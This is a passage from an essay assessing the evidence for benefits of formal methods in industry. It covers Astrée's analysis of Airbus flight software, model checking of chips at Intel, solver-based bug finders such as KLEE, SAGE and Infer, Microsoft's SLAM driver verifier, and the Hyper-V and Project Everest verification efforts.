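`y` always equals `x`, so it never exceeds 100. But no test involves `y`, so after widening raises its upper bound to infinity, narrowing cannot lower it again. The analyser then gives a false alarm that `y + 1` might exceed the largest integer the computer can store.

To remove the warning, the analyser needs a relational domain, which lets it record facts about several variables together. The octagon domain, for example, records limits on the sum or difference of two variables. Here it records that `x − y` is 0 at the start and after each pass. Since `x` is at most 99 inside the loop, so is `y`, and the warning disappears.

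The extra precision takes more computing time. The work for an octagon grows with the cube of the number of variables, so ten thousand variables would require on the order of a trillion operations. An analyser's designers therefore have to choose which facts are worth recording for which variables.

### Ariane 5 and PolySpace

The first Ariane 5 rocket failed about 40 seconds after launch on 4 June 1996. In the course slides *Introduction*, Miné (2012) attributes the failure to the conversion of a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The software did not check that the number would fit, and the conversion raised an unhandled error that shut down the computer.

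Interval analysis looks for this kind of error, but it might not have prevented the accident. The engineers had reused code from Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the number small enough. An analyser that assumed Ariane 4's speeds would have raised no alarm, while one that allowed for any reading the sensors could produce would have flagged the line. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, treated the accident as a case study in system engineering. RVS's *The Ariane 5 Failure*, a collection of commentary, finds compelling his argument that the failure had little to do with software. That seems slightly too strong, but someone did have to give the software, or any analyser, the right assumptions about the new rocket.

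Ariane's manufacturer later used PolySpace, a commercial analyser for run-time errors such as overflow, division by zero and reading outside an array. According to MathWorks' *EADS Ensures Launch Vehicle Dependability*, the company used it on 100,000 lines of Ada, some of them from contractors. MathWorks sells PolySpace, and its summary lists reduced development time and streamlined testing but gives no figure for either.

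False alarms were the main difficulty for general-purpose analysers. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007; first published in 2003) reports that such tools typically fail to clear 5 to 15 per cent of the operations they check. That rate is acceptable when a compiler uses the analysis to remove unnecessary checks. For verification, the paper estimates that even 5 per cent on a program of a few hundred thousand lines would leave several person-years of proof by hand.

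### Astrée at Airbus

Airbus took part in a European research project on this problem with PolySpace, academics and AbsInt, a German toolmaker. Mauborgne recalls in *ASTRÉE* that Patrick Cousot claimed specializing an analyser for one class of programs could make it more precise and faster. Work on Astrée began informally in December 2001, on about 10,000 lines of avionics code. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues report in *Design and Implementation of a Special-Purpose Static Program Analyzer* that the early version analysed a program of that size in less than a minute and raised no false alarms.

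The same analyser raised 1,200 alarms on a program of 132,000 lines. The researchers had chosen a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that each alarm came from a weakness in the analyser. They traced a few alarms back to the point where a range became too wide, then improved the calculation or designed a new domain. One change often removed dozens of alarms, sometimes hundreds. In the end 11 alarms remained, or 3 on some versions of the program.

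Two of the domains show how specialized this work was. The first handles variables that count external events. Interval analysis can't establish an upper bound for such a counter, so it warns of overflow. But the program increments each counter at most once per clock tick, and a ten-hour flight with a tick every 10 milliseconds has only 3.6 million ticks. The clock domain removes these alarms by tracking how each variable compares with the number of ticks so far.

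The second deals with digital filters, which smooth a signal by calculating each output from the latest input and the previous two outputs. A filter with made-up coefficients might be

X′ = 1.5X − 0.7Y + t,

where X is the last output, Y the one before it and t an input between −1 and 1. If the outputs start at 0, interval analysis gives bounds of 1, 2.5, 5.5, 10.9 and 21.2 for the first five, and the bounds keep growing. In reality the output is bounded. Consider the quantity Q = X² − 1.5XY + 0.7Y². If we set t to 0 and substitute X′ for X and X for Y, the algebra gives exactly 0.7Q. Each pass therefore shrinks Q by 30 per cent before the input adds to it, so Q can't grow forever. Working out its limit shows that X always stays within about 14 of zero, apart from rounding errors, which Astrée also takes into account. Points with the same Q form an ellipse, so the researchers called this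 the ellipsoid domain.

Astrée kept the computation for octagons manageable by applying them to many small groups of variables. On this program it used 2,600 groups of about four variables each, of which only 400 improved the result. A full run overnight could find the useful groups, and runs the next day could use only those, which cut the time from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes.

| Program | Lines of code | Time per run | Alarms |
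|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2002 | 10,000 | under 1 minute | 0 |
| Flight control, 2003 | 132,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1,200, reduced to 11 |
| Airbus control program, 2007 | 200,000 | about 6 hours | 467, reduced to 327 by one change |
| A380 fly-by-wire | about 1,000,000 | 14 hours | 0 |
| Spacecraft safety monitor, 2006–08 | 14,000 | under 1 hour | 0 |

The A380's run time and alarm count come from IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), and its code size comes from a talk by Cousot (2007). The analyses ran on different computers, so their run times give only a rough idea of how the analysis scales.

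The row for 2007 is the most informative, because it comes from the customer and describes unfinished work. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris, both Airbus engineers, describe analysing a program of the type the Astrée analyser was built for. The first run still produced 467 alarms. They traced some of these to a small routine whose output ranges were hundreds of times wider than its input ranges. No setting available to them helped, so they cut out a small example and sent it to the researchers, who found that Astrée was widening too often and added an option to widen less often. That left 327 alarms, many in another routine that needed its own investigation.

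The engineers had to examine every alarm because one can hide another. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, give the example of a program that calculates 1/X twice in a row, where X lies between 0 and 10. Astrée warns only about the first division, because it assumes that the program stops there if X is 0 and that X is therefore at least 1 at the second. If the first alarm is real, the lack of alarms on later lines doesn't show that they are free of errors.

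AbsInt, which has sold Astrée since 2009, gives a simpler account of these results than the research papers do. It writes that Astrée proved the absence of run-time errors in the 132,000-line program in 2003, but the paper published that June reported a few remaining alarms. Later refinements may have removed them. AbsInt also presents the analysis of docking software for a European cargo spacecraft as enabling deliveries to the International Space Station. Bertrane and colleagues, who include several of Astrée's designers, explain that the version they analysed was written in C, while the one that flew was in Ada.

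Nearly everyone who has written about these analyses built Astrée or worked for Airbus. A company that tried an analyser and gave up because it raised too many alarms would have little reason to publish, so we can't estimate a success rate from these reports. They do show that a sound analyser can check a very large real program without raising false alarms, which many people would have doubted in 2000.

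### What made the code suitable

The programs were unusually easy to analyse in some ways. Software had generated most of the C from engineers' diagrams, using a small library of hand-written routines. The code had no recursion and never allocated memory while running, so the full set of variables was fixed in advance. It used pointers, which hold the addresses of other data and make C hard to analyse, in only one simple way. Each program was one big loop that read the sensors, did its calculations and set the controls.

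They were hard in other ways, with around 10,000 global variables and long chains of calculations that accumulate rounding errors. But the difficulties were similar across a family of programs, so it was worth designing a domain for each difficulty. The first family took three years, and the second took about a year because the researchers could reuse many domains. The spacecraft's software needed new domains for quaternions, the four-part numbers it used to represent rotations.

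Bertrane and colleagues acknowledge that Astrée can't precisely and efficiently analyse most of the C programs it accepts. Facebook's analyser Infer has to handle much more varied code, and it is designed to find bugs with no guarantee of finding them all.

The property Astrée proved, the absence of run-time errors, was also narrow. A flight-control program that moved the rudder the wrong way would pass if it had no overflow or other run-time error. Airbus chose Astrée partly because proving properties of complete programs with theorem provers did not yet seem, in Delmas and Souyris's words, "within the reach of software engineers".

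### Credit from regulators

Before an airliner can fly, its maker has to satisfy the authorities that its software meets DO-178, an international standard. Makers have traditionally done this with reviews and huge test campaigns, and Urban and Miné put verification at more than half of software development costs. According to Souyris and Delmas, under DO-178B, the version in force in 2007, software was considered good if its development process complied with the standard. A mathematical result about the finished program did not fit naturally into this approach.

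The next version, DO-178C, came into use in the 2010s with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. Together they let a manufacturer use formal methods as certification evidence in place of some tests. Urban and Miné emphasize that the method must be sound, which rules out tools that find many bugs but can miss others. They also emphasize that a result about source code doesn't count for the machine code unless the manufacturer also certifies the compilation.

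Astrée has trouble meeting the second condition because it analyzes C source code, not the machine code that runs. The verified compiler CompCert can extend Astrée's result to the machine code, and Astrée can establish the assumption that CompCert's theorem needs, that the program has no undefined behavior. Each tool makes the other more useful, so it is hard to value these byproducts separately.

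Airbus has used Astrée since 2003, years before the new standard, so regulatory credit can't explain why the company started. Credit may explain why companies keep using such tools, since a proof that replaces tests saves money on every later version. Urban and Miné's list includes both tools that avionics engineers already use and tools they are considering, so it doesn't show how many tests the analysers have replaced. The one figure for CompCert comes from Bernardi and colleagues, who report that it let Airbus improve the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12 per cent.

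### Use today

AbsInt names Airbus, the European Space Agency and Helbako, a car-parts supplier, as users of Astrée. Programs with several interacting processes are harder for Astrée to analyze, because one process can change a variable while another is using it. An Airbus-led project called AstréeA worked on this problem, and a summary by its coordinator, Delmas, still described zero false alarms as a goal. Researchers have also applied interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges of values, to neural networks, but with far weaker results than on flight software.

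There is little recent public evidence about the benefits. Bernardi and colleagues point out in their 2025 chapter that fixing a bug found by verification prevents the failure, which leaves hardly anything to measure. Google could measure the benefit in Android only because its C and C++ code produced hundreds of memory faults a year, and Google could track the decline. The program that Astrée's designers started with had already run for ten years without a run-time error. For software that reliable, most of the benefit would have to come from cheaper testing and from changing the code with more confidence, and Airbus has published few figures on either.

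## Counts of bugs found: model checkers and solvers used as bug finders

Airbus used Astrée to show that a program had no run-time errors, so its engineers had few faults to count. Many other companies use tools from the same research to find faults, and often publish the totals. *Computer-aided verification* (Clarke and Kurshan, 1996) gives a good reason for using the tools to find faults. A design is wrong for most of the time people work on it and becomes right, if at all, only at the end. A method that can prove a correct design correct, but can't easily locate the flaw in an incorrect one, is therefore most useful at the very end of a project.

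Finding faults is also easier than proving that a program has none. A proof has to cover every possible run, because any skipped run might contain a fault, while a single failing run is enough to show that a fault exists. Toolmakers who only want to find faults can therefore give up soundness and save a lot of computing.

### Model checking

Clarke and his student Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, independently invented model checking in the early 1980s. They wanted to avoid writing proofs when verifying systems in which several processes run at once. In *The Birth of Model Checking*, Clarke quotes the 1981 claim that "proof construction is unnecessary in the case of finite state concurrent systems".

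Suppose two programs share a printer and a flag that is 0 when the printer is free. Each program waits until the flag is 0, then sets it to 1 and prints, then sets it back to 0. A program is always at one of three points (waiting, about to set the flag, or printing) and the flag has two values, so the system has at most 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 states. A model checker starts from the state in which both programs are waiting. It lists every state reachable in one step, then in two steps, and so on until there are no new ones. After four steps it reaches a state in which both programs are printing, because each had read the flag as 0 before the other set it to 1.

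The checker prints these four steps as a counterexample. A tester could run the printer thousands of times without hitting that order. In *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009), their Turing Award lecture, Clarke says it is impossible to overestimate the importance of counterexamples and that some people use model checking only to get them. His first checker didn't produce them for many kinds of property. A colleague added the feature to a later version in 1984.

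Model checking is difficult because the number of states doubles with every extra bit of memory. In 1987 Kenneth McMillan, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, realized that the checker could store a formula for a set of states instead of a list. The formula "x = 0", for example, describes half of all the states of a system with a one-bit variable x, however many other variables there are. Researchers stored such formulas compactly as binary decision diagrams and checked systems with more than 10²⁰ states, and later 10¹²⁰. The method fails when the diagrams are themselves huge. Clarke notes that this happens with multiplication, because the diagram for the middle bit of a product grows exponentially with the length of the numbers.

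Emerson recalls that people first reacted to model checking mostly with confusion and disinterest. Model checking came out of research on logics for reasoning about programs, and its inventors shared the goal of that research but found its main technique too laborious. That makes it a fairly clear byproduct of formal methods. Two groups had the idea at about the same time, so it would probably have appeared without either one, but both used temporal logic (a logic for statements about what happens "eventually" or "always"), which other verification researchers had recently applied to programs.

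### Why chips came first

Clarke and Kurshan's article describes a Fujitsu case that shows the new use clearly, because the engineers already knew the design was wrong. In field tests, a communications chip with about 111,000 gates duplicated some data and lost other data several seconds after power-up. Reproducing those seconds in simulation would have taken hundreds of millions of clock cycles. An engineer, Ben Chen, used McMillan's checker on the main components one at a time and found nothing wrong. He then modelled how the components were connected and specified the abnormal behaviour. The checker took under half an hour to find a sequence of more than 50 clock cycles that put the same address into a queue twice.

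Engineers at Bell Laboratories checked a part of a digital television chip that had about 2,500 gates. Their tool found in 90 seconds that a buffer could overflow. After they corrected the error, the same tool proved that the buffer could no longer overflow by searching 2.5 million states of a reduced model instead of roughly 10³⁰. So a bug finder can also produce a proof if the component is small enough. Clarke's group had also found errors that the designers of Futurebus+, an IEEE standard for connecting processors and memory, had missed in its protocol.

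Hardware suited model checking for several reasons. A chip has a fixed amount of memory, so it has a finite number of states. Sifakis points out that a tool can generate an exact model from the engineers' description of the circuit, whereas a model of a C or Java program first needs a precise account of the language. Urban and Miné add that when a system is infinite or too large, someone has to build a simplified model by hand, and the checker's result then holds only for that model. The parts of a chip also mostly move in step with one clock, while the processes in a software system can interleave in a vast number of orders. Companies cannot patch a circuit that is already in customers' computers, so they will pay more to find faults early.

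In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium chip divided some numbers wrongly. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The chip looked up values in a table during division, and Intel explained that a faulty script had left out a few entries. Clarke and Kurshan report that some people put the cost at $500 million. They also note that a proof of the division method would have missed the fault unless the proof covered the script or the table.

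### Twenty faults out of 7,855

Intel used formal verification from early in the Pentium 4 project. Bentley's *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* reports that engineers recorded 7,855 logic bugs before they sent the design for manufacture. Simulated tests found 5,809 of these and reading the code found 1,554. Formal verification, with more than 10,000 separate proofs, found just over 100, or a little more than 1 per cent. Bentley believes that Intel's other checks before manufacture would have missed about 20 of those.

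One of the 20 bugs was in multiplication. It affected only results that the chip was rounding up, and only for certain patterns of digits. With random inputs it would occur about once in 5 × 10²⁰ multiplications, or about once in 16,000 years on a chip doing a billion a second. Simulation had no realistic chance of finding it, because all the simulated tests in the project came to 238 billion clock cycles, about four minutes of running time at 1 GHz.

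Bentley writes that Intel could have faced another recall if this bug had escaped. That may be too strong, because the bug could affect only the rounding. With random inputs, it was also about 50 billion times rarer than the Pentium's division fault, which Intel estimated at one in nine billion. But real data are not random and could have triggered it more often. A bug count gives this bug the same weight as any other.

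The 20 is still a much better measure of what formal verification added than the 100, but it is a judgement by the people who did the work, and most companies publish only a total. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, explain why formal verification tends to add few bugs to the count. If a company tests diligently, testing finds most of the bugs and gets most of the credit. The few that remain are in extreme corners of the design. A little formal verification then finds nothing new, and a thorough effort finds only a few more bugs, so formal verification looks like a poor investment.

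A company also can't easily save on testing by verifying half of a component. Testers list the situations they consider interesting and generate random inputs until they have hit nearly all of them, hoping to also hit situations they didn't think of. For this to work, they need the full list, even if someone has already proved some of those situations safe.

For the Core i7, Intel therefore relied mainly on formal verification to check the whole execution cluster, the component that carries out the chip's more than 2,700 basic operations. The engineers dropped the random testing of listed situations but kept some simpler tests. They used symbolic simulation, which feeds the circuit symbols instead of particular bits and works out each output as a formula, so one calculation covers every input. An operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs. A team of five to eight people spent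 about twenty person-years on the verification, roughly what testing would have needed, or perhaps slightly more.

Three bugs escaped into the first chips, the lowest number for any component. Testing of the whole chip caught two more that the proofs had missed. Of these five, three came from an incorrect specification and two from proofs that the team hadn't finished in time. The comparison between components isn't controlled, and this component may have been the most favourable, since Intel had ten years of experience with it and the required behaviour of arithmetic is unusually well documented. Still, few organisations count the bugs they missed, which is more informative than counting only those they found.

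The work was also less automatic than "model checking" suggests. Kaivola and colleagues emphasize the human verifier over automation, and their proofs relied on a statement of about 800 parts that must hold at every step, which plays the same role in hardware as Hoare's equation for the division loop. They wrote most of their code in reFLect, a language in the ML family, so LCF influenced Intel's work too. To catch false assumptions about the rest of the chip, they turned each one into a check that ran during whole-chip simulation, which led to many corrections. Similar checks could have helped the teams behind the verified distributed systems that Fonseca audited.

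### How a solver finds a crash

Bug finding in software depends mainly on solvers. A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and searches for values that make it true. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, but from the late 1990s solvers became much faster on the formulas that engineers produce, partly because they record the cause of each dead end and avoid repeating it. SMT solvers such as Z3 extend this to numbers, arrays and other data.

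The improvement made bounded model checking practical. Clarke describes a circuit with 9,510 memory elements, whose formula had 4 million variables and 12 million clauses. The solver found the shortest route to the bug, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds. By 2009 he thought bounded model checking was probably the most widely used form of model checking for hardware.

Symbolic execution applies the same idea to one path through a program at a time. Consider this function:

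```
int f(int x, int y) {
    if (x == 3 * y + 7)
        if (x > 1000)
            return x / (y - 400);
    return 0;
}
```

The tool runs the code with the symbols X and Y in place of numbers. At each `if`, it splits into two paths and records the condition for each. At the division, it adds a case in which the divisor is 0. It then passes each set of conditions to the solver.

| Path | Conditions | Solution for X and Y |
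|---|---|---|
| First test fails | X ≠ 3Y + 7 | 0, 0 |
| Second test fails | X = 3Y + 7, X ≤ 1000 | 7, 0 |
| Division succeeds | X = 3Y + 7, X > 1000, Y ≠ 400 | 1003, 332 |
| Division by zero | X = 3Y + 7, X > 1000, Y = 400 | 1207, 400 |

The last row gives a crashing input. With 32-bit numbers, it is the only one among 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take nearly 600 years. The programmer can run `f(1207, 400)` and watch it fail, which confirms that the alarm is real. If the second test were `x > 2000`, the solver would find that the conditions in the last row have no solution, and the tool would report nothing. A simple interval analysis would still raise an alarm, because it doesn't connect the limit on `x` with the value of `y`.

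The weakness is the number of paths. Thirty independent `if` statements give about a billion, and a loop can give an unlimited number. The tool explores as many as it can in the time available, then stops. Stopping early would invalidate a proof, but it doesn't affect the bugs already found.

Cristian Cadar, Daniel Dunbar and Dawson Engler at Stanford ran KLEE, a symbolic execution tool, on 452 programs in 2008 and found 56 serious bugs. Three of them were in Coreutils, the basic commands of many Unix-like systems, and had gone unnoticed for more than 15 years. This is good evidence that ordinary use and the developers' tests had missed bugs. We can't tell from it how many bugs KLEE missed, or how many of the 56 a method that takes less effort would have found.

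Microsoft's SAGE starts from a real input, such as a valid image file. It records the conditions at each branch while the program reads the file, reverses one condition at a time, and uses a solver to build a new file that takes the other branch. Patrice Godefroid and colleagues reported that SAGE found about a third of all the bugs found by file fuzzing (running a program on large numbers of random or altered files) during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft typically ran SAGE last, after static analysers and simpler fuzzers, so these were bugs that the earlier tools had missed. SAGE's share is stronger evidence than KLEE's total, although it depends on the order in which the tools ran. If SAGE had run first, its share would have included many bugs that simpler fuzzers could also find.

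A fair test would apply each method to the same program with the same budget. Huisman and colleagues know of no satisfactory general studies that compare development processes in this way, and they think it may be impossible to put concrete numbers on the costs and benefits of formal methods.

### Infer at Facebook

Infer grew out of research on separation logic, an extension of Hoare's logic for programs that use pointers. Facebook bought the start-up that developed it in 2013. At first the company ran Infer overnight on its whole Android app, and the Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the reports to the programmers who seemed best placed to deal with them. The team thought under 20 per cent of the reports were false alarms, but the programmers fixed almost none of the reported bugs.

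The team then had Infer comment on each change while colleagues were reviewing it. The fix rate rose to over 70 per cent, although the analysis and the rate of false alarms stayed the same. (Facebook put the figure at around 80 per cent in its post about the tool.) Programmers explained that an overnight report made them stop their current work and recall other code, which they might not have written. During review they were already thinking about the code.

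The near-zero figure is based on a few dozen reports at most. The overnight reports also covered code already in the app, where the worst bugs had perhaps already caused trouble and been removed, while the later ones covered new code. Even so, the jump is hard to explain without the change in timing. Researchers had worked hardest on the tool's accuracy, but that was only part of what made it useful.

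A fix rate is also a better measure than a bug count, because someone had to decide that each fixed report was worth acting on. By 2019 programmers had resolved over 100,000 of Infer's reports. It is unknown how many of those problems would have harmed anyone or come up in testing anyway.

One part of Infer went through the same change of purpose as model checking, on a smaller scale. In 2016 some of its researchers were developing a tool to prove that Java programs contain no data races, in which two threads use the same memory at once and at least one of them changes it. They expected to launch it in about a year. Then Facebook's Android engineers, who were converting part of the app to run on several threads, asked for help sooner. The researchers gave up on proving the absence of races and built a bug finder, with a theorem that, under certain assumptions, an idealized version of it reports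 only real races. Programmers fixed more than 2,500 races in the year to March 2018.

### A logic for bugs

Peter O'Hearn, who worked on Infer, published incorrectness logic, a theory for this kind of tool, in 2019, after Facebook had been using Infer for several years. It changes the meaning of Hoare's P {Q} R. In Hoare's logic, R must include every state in which the program can finish, while in incorrectness logic, R must include only states that the program can reach.

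With x = 17 and y = 5, Hoare's division program finishes with r = 2. Hoare's logic lets us claim less than we know, such as that r is below 5. O'Hearn's logic doesn't, because "r is below 5" includes r = 3, which the program never reaches from these inputs, so someone could report a bug that doesn't exist. In return, it lets us ignore paths. *Program analysis* (Bruni and Gori, 2024), a set of teaching slides from the University of Pisa, reproduces O'Hearn's summary: a correctness proof can omit details along each path but must cover every path, while a proof that a bug exists can omit paths but must keep the details. For `f`, following the last row of the table would be enough.

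This gives a mathematical justification for the shortcuts that tools like KLEE and Infer were already taking. In *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, Le, Raad and colleagues (2022) built an analyser called Pulse-X on the theory and found 15 new bugs, which is few compared with Infer's total but enough to show that the logic can guide a working tool. In *On Extending Incorrectness Logic with Backwards Reasoning*, Verbeek, Sefat and colleagues (2025) note that bug-finding tools often still lack the formal basis that verification tools have. They checked their extension of the logic in Isabelle.

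### Repairs by AI

According to Facebook's announcement of *Getafix*, the tool learned from engineers' past fixes and suggested repairs for bugs that Infer had found. Engineers then approved or rejected the repairs.

Language models have since taken this much further. In August 2025 DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which systems built by seven teams searched widely used open-source programs for faults and tried to repair them without human help. The systems found 54 of the faults the organisers had planted, about four fifths, and repaired 43. They also found 18 faults that were already in the programs and supplied repairs for 11. The winning team combined language models with symbolic execution and fuzzing, but the totals don't separate what each contributed.

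The organisers knew how many faults they had planted, so they could also count the ones that every system missed. This was not possible in the KLEE study or at Facebook. Planted faults may be easier to find than ones that have survived years of use, so the systems may miss a larger share of real faults.

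## Company accounts: formal methods at Microsoft and Amazon Web Services

Facebook's researchers stopped trying to prove the absence of data races because engineers needed a tool sooner. Over the past 25 years, staff at Microsoft and at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, have described many similar decisions and a few decisions to prove more. Nearly all of these accounts come from people who built the tools.

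### Checking device drivers

A device driver connects Windows to hardware, such as a printer. Most drivers run inside the kernel, where a fault can crash the whole computer. According to *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006), driver bugs caused 85 per cent of system crashes in Windows XP.

Drivers use the kernel through an interface that had over 800 functions in 2004, with rules about the order in which a driver may call them. One rule is that a driver must acquire and release a lock in strict alternation. This simplified fragment obeys it:

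```
if (x > 0) acquire(lock);
count = count + 1;
if (x > 0) release(lock);
```

An ordinary compiler can't check the rule, because whether a call is allowed depends on earlier calls. In 2000 Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani of Microsoft Research started SLAM, a tool to check such rules automatically. SLAM replaces the C program with an abstraction in which every variable is either true or false. In this example, the abstraction starts with one variable, which records whether the lock is held. Each of the two tests of `x` can go either way, so the abstraction has four paths. One path skips `acquire` and then calls `release`, which breaks the rule.

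SLAM then uses symbolic execution to check whether the real program can follow that path. The path would need `x` to be at most 0 at the first test and above 0 at the second, which is impossible. So SLAM adds a second variable, "x > 0", and searches again. Now the two tests always agree and no path breaks the rule. This proves that the real program follows the rule, because the abstraction includes every path the program can follow.

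Researchers call this method counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It keeps only the facts that matter to the rule, but it can keep adding variables forever, so SLAM needs a time limit. Pointers are another problem, because if `count` and `x` could refer to the same memory location, adding 1 might change the result of the second test, and the proof would fail.

Ball, Cook and colleagues (2004), in *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*, describe full proofs of correctness as a goal that "remains largely unrealized" and place SLAM among the less ambitious projects that followed. They built SLAM largely from other byproducts of formal methods. It used binary decision diagrams and an automatic theorem prover, and most of its code was in OCaml, a descendant of ML. Susanne Graf and Hassen Saïdi had introduced its style of abstraction in 1997, using the proof assistant PVS. This is good evidence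 for the third premise of the precedent argument, at least for this tool, since SLAM would have lacked most of its parts without the earlier research.

### From research prototype to required check

In March 2001 SLAM found its first real bug, in a floppy disk driver. A Windows manager had supplied the bug as a test. By autumn 2002 the prototype had run on only about twenty drivers, with a small set of rules. Ball and colleagues titled their account of that period "Descent into Chaos". Two specialists hired by the Windows division found some of SLAM's modules incomplete. The theorem prover's licence didn't allow Microsoft to release it with SLAM, so the team had to write a new prover. Most people in the division were unsure whether the project had succeeded and "wanted someone else to tell them how they should feel".

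The project benefited when a Windows manager had the team write down what the tool must achieve, including at most one false error in every four reports, and when a vice-president approved more staff and machines in April 2003. The product, Static Driver Verifier, needed only the scripts developers already used to build their drivers. At a conference that November, outside developers tried it on their own drivers, and almost all found at least one bug.

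SLAM still needed people to write its rules and a simplified model of the rest of Windows. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, the team's 2011 retrospective, reports a senior manager's remark that writing rules took a PhD. By Windows 7 the tool had more than 210 rules, and engineers and interns with no background in formal verification had written or revised 150 of them. Each rule applied to thousands of drivers, which made the effort worthwhile. When the designers of a newer driver interface could not express one of its rules naturally, they tried to change the interface.

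Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2010) report in *SLAM2* that a new version of the engine cut false alarms from 25.7 per cent to under 4 per cent on the older type of driver. The headline figure seems to add two percentages with different denominators, the share of checks that gave no useful result and the share of reported defects that were false, so the separate figures are more informative.

| Test results | Old rules, old engine | New rules, old engine | New rules, new engine |
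|---|---|---|---|
| Older drivers: false defects | 31 of 157 (20%) | 51 of 564 (9%) | 2 of 512 (0.4%) |
| Older drivers: checks with no useful result | 285 of 4,692 (6%) | 123 of 5,727 (2%) | 187 of 5,727 (3%) |
| Newer drivers: false defects | 75 of 300 (25%) | 0 of 271 | 0 of 271 |

Better rules and a better model of Windows removed all the false defects on the newer drivers, and the engine made no difference there. On the older drivers, the engine mattered too. Improving only the engine would have missed much of the gain.

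The old engine also made the opposite mistake, sometimes reporting a proof it did not have. Ball and colleagues discovered this by comparing engines, and call it "a real but little acknowledged problem with verification tools". The new engine missed two real defects that Yogi, another Microsoft engine, found, while Yogi missed 18 that the new engine found. So the method is sound in theory, but a pass from a particular version of the tool was weaker evidence than a proof.

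Microsoft required its own Windows 7 drivers to pass the check. It ran the tool after all its others and still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers, all of which it fixed. This is better evidence than a plain total because the other tools had missed these bugs, as with SAGE's share of the Windows 7 fuzzing bugs. The retrospective says about 10 per cent of the defects reported in older drivers were false, compared with 0.4 per cent in the 2010 paper. The 2010 paper's test suites included drivers with deliberately planted defects, which may explain some of the difference.

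The team had no reliable data on drivers from other companies, even though it had called the quality of those drivers the most important factor in Windows's stability. So we can't tell how many crashes the tool prevented.

Microsoft has since retired Static Driver Verifier (SDV). Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement* explains that the company will concentrate on CodeQL, which stores code as a database that developers can query for particular patterns. CodeQL works on more kinds of driver project, and a dedicated team at GitHub maintains its engine. CodeQL can't read SDV's rules, so Microsoft has to rewrite any it wants to keep. Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier Concepts* confirms that the driver kit for Windows 24H2 does not include SDV.

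Part of the reason may be that the verifier was hard to extend. Lahiri, Lal and colleagues report in *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier* that it gave false alarms on classes of driver whose environment nobody had modelled, and that it struggled with memory corruption. Lal and Qadeer, who put a later engine into the tool, explain in *Powering the Static Driver Verifier using Corral* that an exact model of memory is often too slow to analyse, while a simpler one can be inaccurate. CodeQL took less effort to maintain, but its queries generally don't prove that a driver obeys a rule, so Microsoft gave up that guarantee.

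### The Hyper-V proof

Hyper-V lets one computer run several operating systems and keeps them isolated from one another. From 2007 to 2010, researchers from Microsoft and several German institutions tried to verify the version Microsoft was selling. The German research ministry funded part of the work. *VCC* (Cohen, Dahlweid et al., 2009) describes the target as 100,000 lines of C and 5,000 lines of assembly code that were not written with verification in mind. Microsoft Research's *VCC* page gives a total of about 60,000 lines, perhaps because it counts less of the code.

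VCC, the tool they built, checks C programs with annotations that an ordinary compiler ignores. In a much simplified example, each virtual machine has a state, such as active or terminating, and a flag that shows whether it has received a signal. The programmer adds the condition that only an active machine can have the flag set. When VCC checks a function that sets the flag, it can't prove that the condition still holds afterwards, because the machine might be terminating. If the programmer adds the precondition that the machine is active, the proof succeeds, and VCC checks that every caller meets the precondition. The real data structure has 98 fields, and several processors may change the data at once.

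Processors cache recent translations of memory addresses, and Hyper-V has to imitate this cache for each virtual machine. A simple way of doing this can slow some programs by half or more, so Hyper-V uses a long method with dozens of optimizations. The researchers also had to build the first accurate formal models of the cache before they could prove anything about this method.

Schulte (2008) claimed that VCC's method "scales to real-world production code". *Theory of Multi Core Hypervisor Verification*, by Cohen, Paul and Schmaltz, reports that when the project ended in 2010, "crucial and tricky portions" of Hyper-V had been verified. They add that nobody was close to a complete theory of why such a hypervisor is correct, even on paper. The 2008 claim was at best true of single functions. Someone who had read only the mid-project papers would have expected a much better result.

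VCC translates C into Boogie, a small language for stating verification problems, and Boogie produces formulas for the SMT solver Z3. Boogie came from Spec#, an earlier Microsoft project to add specifications to C#. Rustan Leino, who had also written one of SLAM's checkers, used Boogie and Z3 in Dafny, a programming language in which people write specifications and code together. Ironclad and IronFleet, the verified systems mentioned earlier, both used Dafny. The Hyper-V project deserves credit for VCC and for a tool that shows how Z3 spent its time on a proof, but little for Dafny, which was built on the same tools as VCC, not on VCC itself.

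### Project Everest

In 2016 Microsoft Research, the French institute Inria and several universities began Project Everest to build a verified replacement for the software behind HTTPS, the protocol for secure web pages. They wrote most of the code in F*, a language with very expressive types, and compiled much of it to C.

The complete replacement has not come into general use, but some of its components have. Firefox has included code from HACL*, Everest's cryptographic library, since 2017, and the Linux kernel also uses some of it. In 2025 Jonathan Protzenko, a HACL* developer, announced that Python's default hash functions now came from the library, about 15,000 lines of verified C.

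EverParse, another component, generates parsers, which check that incoming data has the right format. Given a developer's description of the format, it produces C code with a proof that the code accepts only data in that format and never reads outside the message. Microsoft uses such parsers on network traffic that reaches Hyper-V's virtual switch, so verified code now protects the product whose full verification stopped in 2010. This proof was feasible because a few pages are enough to describe a message format, whereas nobody has written such a description of a hypervisor.

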